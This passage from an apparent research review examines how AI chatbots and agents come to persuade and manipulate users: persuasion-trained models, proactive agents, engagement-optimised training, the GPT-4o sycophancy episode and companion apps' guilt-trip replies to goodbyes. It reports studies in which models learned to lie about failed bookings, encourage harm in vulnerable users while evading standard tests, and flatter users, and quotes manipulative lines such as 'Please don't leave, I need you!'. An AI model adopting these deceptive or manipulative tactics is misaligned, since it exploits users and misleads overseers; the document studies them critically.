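Reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for persuading. Cheng and You trained a small model this way, with a reward based on how far it moved the listener. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against two listeners it had never practised on, so it had learned more than a quirk of its training partner. However, it remained far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1.

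A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation teaches slowly. If the listener agrees after six exchanges, the reward doesn't reveal whether the opening question or the final offer made the difference. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tackle this problem with a method called PROBE-RPO, which they published in October 2026. After each turn, their software makes a temporary copy of the simulated listener and puts three yes-or-no questions to it. They ask whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is being persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question, the software takes the probability that the listener would answer yes and subtracts the probability of a no. The average of the three results is a belief score, B, between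 −1 and 1, and the reward for turn t is half the change in that score:

reward = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

Training then credits each message with the change in belief it causes immediately and the changes that follow later, and adds a larger reward or penalty for the final outcome. An opening question that doesn't itself change the listener's belief can still earn credit if it makes the fourth message effective. The horizon, meaning the future turns whose results the training takes into account, is therefore the whole conversation, which ran to at most six turns in training.

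The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, which covered topics like health care, money and personal relationships. The best comparison model trained only on end-of-conversation scores reached 35.8%, and the best model without any such training, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. Both kinds of reward were necessary. When the researchers removed the reward for the final outcome, full agreement fell to 19.2%, because the model made listeners more receptive without getting them to commit.

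The trained model's conversations also followed a pattern. About 80% of its opening messages asked about the listener's concerns, while concrete proposals and requests for a commitment came mostly in the middle turns. Nobody had instructed the model to use this order, which is evidence that it learned the strategy in training. The pattern also comes closer to planning than anything in the six-turn debates, because a persuader who opens with a question delays making its case. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar sequence without the special training. It may have picked up the habit from human writing or its own earlier training, or it may have worked out in each conversation that asking first was sensible.

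The simulation's design rewarded this approach. Liu and colleagues gave each listener a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure, and instructed it to become permanently resistant to any tactic that the persuader used more than twice without progress. Asking questions first and avoiding pressure makes sense against such a listener. The rules draw on psychological research, but the researchers chose details such as the limit of two uses. On a smaller set of scenarios, the model's success rate ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which language model played the listener. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the strategy would work on people.

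Their success rate also counts both fair and unfair persuasion. None of the three questions was about whether the listener felt pressured, though the researchers suggest that such a question could be used to penalise manipulation.

Simulations of this sort can't show what days add beyond more turns, because a simulated listener doesn't sleep on an argument, talk it over with a relative or start to look forward to a daily message. Moore and colleagues found that even within a single conversation, ordinary simulated listeners don't change their minds the way people do. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, real people's political views barely moved. More turns seem to help a capable model persuade within a single conversation, but the case that weeks of planning make it more persuasive still rests largely on analogy with human salespeople and swindlers.

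### Agents that write first

For the seven-day experiment, researchers had to build the memory and the check-ins themselves. By the end of 2026, consumers could get both in an ordinary product. OpenAI launched its Dots in September and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds ways to help "before you ask". It might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock, connects to more than 4,000 apps and gradually learns the user's preferences and way of thinking. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT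 Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

Meta released its rival product, Muse, only to adults in the United States, three weeks before Dots came out. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an assistant that reads the user's email, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card. It remembers preferences, makes unprompted suggestions and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can also take on goals that last for months, such as a yearlong exercise plan. Meta says that once a user has shared a goal, Muse "advances the work on its own" (quoted in ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

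Much of this planning is what a person would want from a human assistant. Someone who asks for help with an exercise plan may be glad of reminders, and an agent that plans them weeks ahead is serving the user's own goal. The same abilities become a concern when the agent also serves someone else's goals.

One candidate is the company that runs it. Both products have paid subscriptions, so their makers have a reason to want users to feel they can't do without the product. Meta also sells advertising on an enormous scale, and information from an agent that reads someone's email would be valuable to advertisers. Meta says that Muse contains no advertisements and that the company keeps conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this depends on Meta's policy rather than on how the system is built, at least until Meta releases a promised version whose workings the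 company itself cannot observe.

Sellers also stand to gain from influencing agents. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which outside companies could influence research agents to favour their products, and simulated users then chose those products more often. An agent might also acquire a goal that nobody chose for it if its training rewarded whatever kept people coming back.

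Both companies rely heavily on the user's approval as a safeguard. Muse stops to ask before it does anything consequential, and a Dot needs permission to buy something. This protects people from an agent that acts without their knowledge, but it protects them less from persuasion, because a persuasive agent works by getting the user to approve.

None of these experiments tested Dots or Muse. Gressel's group built its own agent, Wang's group used research systems, and the persuasion benchmarks tested models with no access to anyone's accounts. The results give reasons to test such products, but they don't show how often either one manipulates its users. A direct test would have to follow real users for weeks and compare their choices with those of similar people whose agent never messaged them first. Reading individual messages would not be enough, because a tip about a cheaper television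 looks the same whether the agent is working for the customer or for the shop.

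## How can training produce manipulation that nobody asked for?

A chatbot may learn to use guilt trips that its company never wanted if training scores its replies by people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another ten minutes of chat. The model can get a better reaction by giving a more useful reply or by changing the user so that they react more favourably. Training will favour whichever method raises the score more, even if no designer had the second in mind.

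### Serving the user or changing the user

Suppose a companion chatbot talks with the same person every day for T days, and its training maximises the total time that person spends chatting:

total = m(u_1, a_1) + m(u_2, a_2) + … + m(u_T, a_T)

Here a_t is the chatbot's style of reply on day t, u_t is the user's state of mind on that day, and m is the number of minutes the user stays. The user's state tomorrow depends on their state today and on today's reply. T is the horizon. If T is 1, only the user's reaction today counts. With a larger T, a reply that loses a few minutes today can raise the total if it makes the user stay longer on later days.

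An example with invented numbers shows how much the horizon can matter. A supportive chatbot gets 10 minutes of use a day. A clinging chatbot puts people off a little and gets only 8, but each day it has a 5% chance of making the user dependent. From the next day on, a dependent user stays for 30 minutes a day. The chance that a user is not yet dependent on day t is 0.95^(t−1), so the clinging chatbot's expected use that day is 30 − 22 × 0.95^(t−1) minutes. Over T days, its expected total is 30T − 440(1 − 0.95^T) minutes, compared with 10T for the supportive chatbot.

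| Horizon in days | Supportive: total minutes | Clinging: expected total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 7 | 70 | 77.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 554 |

Training would favour a supportive chatbot if the horizon were four days or less, and a clinging one if it were five days or more. After 30 days, the clinging chatbot would have made about 79% of its users dependent, even though the training objective counts only minutes.

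Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem in general terms. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The system loses 100 points for showing the first one, but doing so turns Bob into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. Over three or more steps, it therefore scores higher by converting him. They also prove a result for a simplified case in which the system can change the user permanently and with certainty. If the changed user can give a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever would, changing the user is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

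Scoring every reply by the preferences the user had at the start is an imperfect remedy. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user endorsed at first but would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a user's preferences should count: those held before, during or after the preferences change, or some mixture. Each one either rewarded some unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

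### The founding experiment

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would respond to this kind of incentive. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, training made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated behaviour less likely.

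In the first of four settings, therapy, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them and even offered tips. In the booking setting, the model tried to buy a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

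These habits emerged within a few rounds. In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unlikely among people seeking therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a small share of vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It told them apart by clues in their background, such as signs that a person relied heavily on the chatbot. The result also held when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

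This sort of targeting is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 of these users would include about two who received the harmful advice. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit) often showed no change after training, even when all users were vulnerable, and showed none when only 2% were.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the model had become safer. Having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model then learned to talk people out of the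 trip, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed manipulating the user for that purpose. A model's written reasoning may not match how it produces its answer, so this does not prove intent.

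No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit users who do this, but not how common they are among real people. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The model mostly won approval from users without changing them first, so the experiment did not test the slower process in the invented example, where a chatbot gives up minutes today and gains a dependent user later.

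### Do real people reward harmful replies?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's ratings makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing scores one point more than correcting it, training with β = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers to about 40%. A model that never agreed with the claim would stay at zero, because this training can only amplify answers the model already gives.

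Shapira and colleagues tested how often real scoring programs, which predict people's ratings, favour agreement. They took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available scoring programs gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger batch increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Human preferences therefore often push a model toward the truth, but on a large minority of questions they encourage it to agree with a user's mistake.

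In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for cases in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. In some conversations it confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

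That supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that some users approve of replies that may harm them. But it is only a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may simply want to defer to someone else. They also tested a scoring program trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the more problematic reply a higher score, so training with it would not reliably have removed the behaviour.

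Competition for an audience can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They instructed the models to stay truthful, but harmful content such as misleading sales claims and disinformation still increased in 18 of 20 comparisons after training, by at most 3.3 percentage points. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches in the one case the researchers checked, choosing them 56% of the time. Training for approval seems to make harmful content more likely, though not in every case.

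### Training for engagement in real products

Companies have openly trained chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai did it. Its developers built scoring programs to predict, for example, whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. For each message, the chatbot drafted several replies, typically four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This made conversations up to 70% longer. Reinforcement learning would have changed the chatbot itself, rather than only selecting among its replies.

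In a separate 30-day test, the most effective scoring program predicted both whether users would continue and whether they would ask for a different reply. It increased the number of users still active on day 30 by about 30%. A program that predicted only whether users would continue lengthened conversations by 24% and raised retention by 12%. One that predicted only requests for a different reply hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention by 25%. Some of the increase in retention may therefore have come from fewer bad replies, which is an ordinary way to improve a service. Irvine and colleagues measured engagement but not dependence or manipulation, so their results don't show how much of the increase benefited users.

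What a model learns also depends on which user reaction its training rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's assistant partly to earn heart emojis. At the strongest setting, hearts rose by 28%, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, while the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often send a heart when a pleasant conversation is ending, so the model learned to end conversations. It wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes repeated its goodbye in message after message. A companion that begs people to stay does the opposite, but the cause is the same, because in both cases the model could raise its score in a way that its designers hadn't intended.

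The best-known case is the update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

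The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the old version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which can overstate long-term approval.

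This accident had several possible causes, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. But although the episode involved real users, it resembles the experiment by Williams and colleagues in that training partly on user approval apparently made a model more sycophantic, and the usual tests missed it.

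### Short horizons and users who leave

One objection is that current training has too short a horizon to produce slow manipulation. Williams and colleagues could not get useful results from ten steps, and the persuasion training with PROBE-RPO covered at most six turns. If a model learns only from the reaction to its next message, training does not reward it for making someone dependent over several days.

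But training with a short horizon can still reward influence that works immediately, such as flattery that gets a thumbs-up in the same turn. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that short-term ratings reward agreement and validation even when a user would benefit from being challenged.

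Companies also consider longer periods when they decide which version of a model to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The training optimised one reply at a time, but after the public launch, Meta tested each new version against the current one on real users for seven days. Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, and the amount of use among active users rose by up to 19.4%.

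A seven-day test can favour a habit that nothing in the training encouraged. If one version of the companion in the invented example happened to be clingy, it would lose a one-day test but win a seven-day test by 77 minutes to 70. There is no evidence that this happened at Meta. The company tracked qualities such as tone, needless refusals and repetitive phrases, but dependence is not among the measures that Nie and colleagues list.

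Training itself may also target longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method for recommending posts on Pinterest with the explicit goal of retaining users. Han and colleagues name retention as a possible future target for chatbots. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. None of these studies has trained a chatbot on weeks of real use and checked whether it made people dependent, so that part of the argument remains a prediction.

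A company that wants to keep its users has a reason to avoid manipulation that annoys them, but it won't see a drop in use when people like the behaviour. The twelfth version of Meta's characters did extremely well with one of the scoring programs, but it overused emojis, and use among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta noticed the drop and adjusted its training. The GPT-4o update, however, got through its trial because people liked it.

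Average use can also rise while many people leave. Suppose the clinging chatbot in the invented example also loses 5% of its not-yet-dependent users every day, while the supportive one loses nobody. After 30 days, nearly half of the clinging chatbot's users have left and nearly half are dependent. Its average use, counting everyone who started, is still 383 minutes, compared with 300 for the supportive chatbot. If it lost 10% a day, its average would never catch up with the supportive chatbot's. The threat of losing users therefore protects people only if enough of them leave before they become dependent.

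After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users later resent. It may do less to prevent dependence, because a dependent user might return every day and sincerely report being satisfied.

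## Which human-like features give a chatbot influence over its user?

Training for engagement will favour guilt trips only if they work, and they could hardly work if people treated chatbots like calculators, but most people don't. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which viewers watched a few triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Computers can prompt a similar response. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) cites a 1994 paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber, which showed that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers. Someone who feels rude for ignoring a chatbot's question is following such a rule.

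Chatbots also create social presence, the feeling of being with someone who responds. In Laura Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that almost all users know they are talking to an AI but respond socially anyway.

Companion products usually combine many human-like features, which makes it hard to tell which ones influence users. The evidence is fairly good for warmth and emotional appeals, but limited for most of the others.

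### Names, personas and voices

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on these features. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. About 68% rated it human-like, and 75% rated it conscious. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants talked about how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

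The researchers then varied two sets of features, presentation and sociability, in chats with 2,400 people in six countries. For presentation, the human-like version had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji, casual language and replies that varied in speed and length, while the machine-like version had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style. For sociability, they compared a warm, empathetic chatbot that asked friendly follow-up questions with a factual one. Either set alone raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised them by 0.39.

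People sent somewhat more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the least human-like one, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real rewards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the two versions received almost the same number. Participants did not rate the human-like version as more competent or intelligent either, which may explain why they did not trust it with more points.

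Results also differed between countries. In Brazil, the human-like features made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the human-like presentation without the added warmth had the opposite effect. These comparisons are exploratory and included only about 100 people per version in each country.

Older research found larger effects, possibly because even the most machine-like version of GPT-4o converses fluently, so a name and an emoji make less difference. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies from 2014 to 2021 in which human-like cues made people trust a self-driving car more, disclose more data and comply more with a customer-service chatbot. Schimmelpfennig's experiment also can't separate the effect of the name from that of the emoji or the casual tone. The test was also mild, because the chats lasted five minutes at most, avoided sensitive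 subjects, and used a chatbot instructed not to claim a body or emotions.

The evidence on voice is weaker. A voice conveys age, gender and mood, so it should increase social presence. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, describes a pooled analysis in which mental-health chatbots helped more when they used more than text. But that analysis compared different chatbots in different trials, so something other than the voice could explain the result. A four-week trial that randomly assigns people to text or voice is a better test.

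### Feelings, confidences and memories

A chatbot that seems hurt or needy can make its user feel obliged to it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed this in the 1990s with the Tamagotchi, a toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Owners knew it wasn't alive and looked after it anyway. Turkle argues that people are wired to respond to anything that seems to need their care. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) cites the phrase "the love that we shared" as an example of companion products claiming an emotional stake in the relationship to keep people using them. The farewell experiments below show that some of these appeals change users' behaviour.

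A chatbot that claims to have had human experiences may influence its user through reciprocal disclosure, the habit of sharing something personal when someone else does. If it mentions a lonely childhood, the user has a reason to mention their own. The evidence for this is weak. In the seven-day texting experiment, the AI partner had an invented life story, but the researchers did not compare it with a partner that had none. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues excluded such claims altogether.

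There is better evidence that a chatbot can get people to confide in it by responding well to what they say. In experiments by Li and colleagues, people disclosed more when a chatbot acknowledged and validated their emotions. In a survey of Replika users, those who felt more social presence also disclosed more, although the disclosure could have come first. Anecdotal evidence also comes from contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. According to Fortune (2025), they said that users shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that such data turned up more often than in similar projects for other companies.

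Confiding in a chatbot could make a person easier to persuade later, because it reveals what they fear or want, or because people trust those they have confided in. None of these studies tested whether people who disclosed more were then more likely to do what the chatbot asked.

Memory could strengthen disclosure and attachment. In loneliness research, users say they feel recognised when a chatbot refers to something they told it earlier. A shared history also makes a companion harder to replace, since a new one would know nothing about the user. De Freitas and colleagues report that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. This suggests people can become attached to a particular, consistent partner, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory or show that memory makes anyone more compliant.

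### Constant availability and approval

A chatbot can answer at three in the morning and never needs a favour in return, unlike a friend, who may be asleep, busy or annoyed. Kaffee and colleagues explain the appeal with attachment theory, which describes how people come to rely on someone who is dependably there when they are upset. Constant availability should appeal most to people who are anxious about rejection, and in one study they were more likely to treat AI as human and look to it for validation. Most of the evidence on availability comes from interviews and online posts, which show that users value it but don't show that it gives a chatbot more power over their decisions.

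A company can also make money by restricting access to a chatbot once people rely on it. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companion apps that limited how much users could talk. The paper treats such limits as a step toward charging for the relationship. It proposes the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. A limit that interrupts an emotional conversation puts far more pressure on a user than the same limit in a search engine.

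There is somewhat stronger evidence that validation gives a chatbot influence. Li and colleagues report that how empathetically a chatbot responds can affect how supported people feel, how much they engage and how much they trust it. This does not necessarily conflict with the trust game, because discussing cooking with a warm chatbot is different from being comforted by one. A chatbot that agrees that a user's friends treat them badly may also earn trust by taking the user's side.

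### What happens when a user says goodbye

The most detailed evidence on emotional appeals comes from the study by De Freitas and colleagues that includes the line "I exist solely for you, remember?" They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since users can just close the app. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common expressions such as "gtg" (got to go). A farewell appeared in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, 11.8% of those from an earlier loneliness experiment, and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The rate could exceed 50% in the longest conversations, though some of that increase may occur because a longer conversation has more places for one of the expressions to appear.

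Users who say goodbye reveal that they are about to leave while the app still has time to respond. To find out how apps use this information, the researchers audited six of the most popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two people classified 200 replies from each app.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average across these five was 37.4%, and Flourish gave none. Some press reports, such as Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged*, cite an overall figure of 43% from the abstract of another version of the paper. A 2026 summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* gives the figure as "over one-third", consistent with 37.4%.

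The result for Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the other apps' tactics came from. Flourish focuses on mental health and was the only one of the six with no paid extras at the time, so either its purpose or its business model could explain the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked with popular characters chosen at random, some of whom may have had possessive personalities.

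They identified six tactics and tested five of them in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit (some replies used more than one), how many messages people sent after receiving it, and how much a separate group wanted to quit an app that used it, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to a goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit |
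|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" (while grabbing the user's arm) | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
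| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The message counts come from an experiment with 1,161 people who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of the replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did.

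Headlines about this study often say that manipulation increased engagement "up to 14 times". That figure compares the number of messages people sent after the most effective tactic, fear of missing out, with the number they sent after a polite goodbye. Most people sent nothing after the polite goodbye, so the average was only 0.23 messages. Fear of missing out raised the average to 3.60, an increase of between 14 and 15 times the original 0.23. People therefore sent about three more messages on average, and they stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The clingy "I need you" was the least effective of the five tactics on both measures.

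People who heard that Jessie had "one more thing" to say were more curious than others. Their curiosity statistically accounted for part of the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not account for any of it. Anger also led people to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off. Guilt did not explain the extra engagement, even when the message was an obvious guilt trip. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because people seldom feel guilty about leaving someone they met fifteen minutes ago. A user who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel guiltier.

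Curiosity is a plausible explanation but not a certain one, because people reported their feelings only after they had finished chatting. The design of the message also made at least one of the additional messages almost inevitable, since a person had to write back to hear the "one more thing".

Social rules seem to have played a part too. Among 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they were leaving in three-quarters and was polite about it in 43%. One person whom Jessie had supposedly grabbed by the arm offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". These people knew that Jessie was software, but many still softened their exit as they might with a person.

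In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This suggests that the tactic doesn't need an established relationship, but the conversations were too short to show much about what months of conversation would add.

The scores for wanting to quit come from 1,137 people who only read a short exchange with an imaginary app. Neediness, pressure and restraint made them want to quit and warn others. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, did neither, so it was also among the least risky for the company. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but evidently not bad enough to act on.

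Recognising the tactic may help a little. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they sensed manipulative intent. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulation, cites research in which people who had identified a manipulative design still said it influenced them.

All the participants were adults, most had no existing bond with the chatbot, and nobody followed up with them. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents, who may be easier to influence, as a priority for future research.

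### Messages the chatbot sends first

A chatbot that can message users first doesn't need to stop them from leaving, because it can draw them back the next day. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on internal documents about a Meta project called Omni. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that Meta and a contractor called Alignerr were developing chatbots that would send friendly, unprompted follow-up messages on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the training guidelines, which said the project would provide value for users and "help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

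According to The Decoder, the project allowed a chatbot to write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and then to send only one follow-up. The limit on follow-ups would prevent a stream of pleading messages. The five-message requirement would direct messages to people who had already shown an interest in the chatbot and were presumably more likely to reply.

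An unprompted message might work through felt obligation, since many people find it rude to leave a friendly question unanswered. It might also just remind them that the app exists, as any notification does. The reports about Omni describe what the company wanted, but not whether the messages worked. Most other evidence is about preferences. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) mentions a study of 272 people who preferred a more proactive AI when it was recommending things to them. Wanting an assistant to suggest a film is very different from giving in to a companion that says it misses you. The evidence that unprompted messages affect trust, disclosure or compliance is therefore weak.

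Researchers are nevertheless making the feature more flexible. *Proactive AI* (October 2026) describes a system that can start a new exchange after both sides have said goodbye, without new input from the user or an agreement to talk again. This could be useful for reminding the user of an appointment. In a companion app that makes money from engagement, a goodbye would no longer guarantee that the conversation was over.

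### How often do general-purpose models encourage a bond?

The farewell audit covered companion apps, but people also confide in general-purpose chatbots. Researchers test the models behind these chatbots using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers.

*DarkBench* (2025) tests models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. It put 660 prompts to 14 models and used another model to check the answers for six kinds of dark pattern. According to *AI Watchdog*, about half of the conversations contained a dark pattern. The prompts were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the figure isn't the rate in everyday use.

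Kaffee and colleagues' INTIMA focuses on companionship. They began with 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI companions and identified recurring themes such as loneliness, love and giving the AI a name. They then had language models write 368 messages on these themes. In one, the user calls the chatbot "the only one who truly understands me". Another model checked each reply to these messages for behaviour that strengthens the bond, such as flattery, human-like emotion or prolonging the conversation, and for behaviour that maintains a boundary, such as pointing out that the chatbot is a program or encouraging the user to talk to other people.

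All four models tested strengthened the bond with the user more often than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 strengthened it most often and Microsoft's Phi-4 least often. When a user expressed gratitude and love, Gemma replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)", while Claude replied that it was glad to help and encouraged the user to look after their human relationships too. All four models rarely presented the AI as better than human company.

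Some models were careful in one situation but not in another. Claude was the most likely to resist a human-like role when users talked about intimacy, but it and Gemma set the fewest boundaries when users revealed that they were vulnerable. OpenAI's o3-mini did better with vulnerable users. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users need them most, but this seems too general given o3-mini's result. It is also debatable whether a comforting reply to someone in distress is a failure only because it doesn't mention a therapist.

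The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products. The benchmark also scored only one reply per prompt, using a single automated judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) later applied the same categories with three judges, who each gave a different rating in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if they had chosen at random among the three possible ratings. The scoring therefore seems fairly consistent, although all three judges are language models and could make the same mistakes about what counts as a healthy reply.

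Neither benchmark measures what happens to the user, and in the experiments with Gemini, manipulative cues did not reliably predict persuasion.

### The case for warmth

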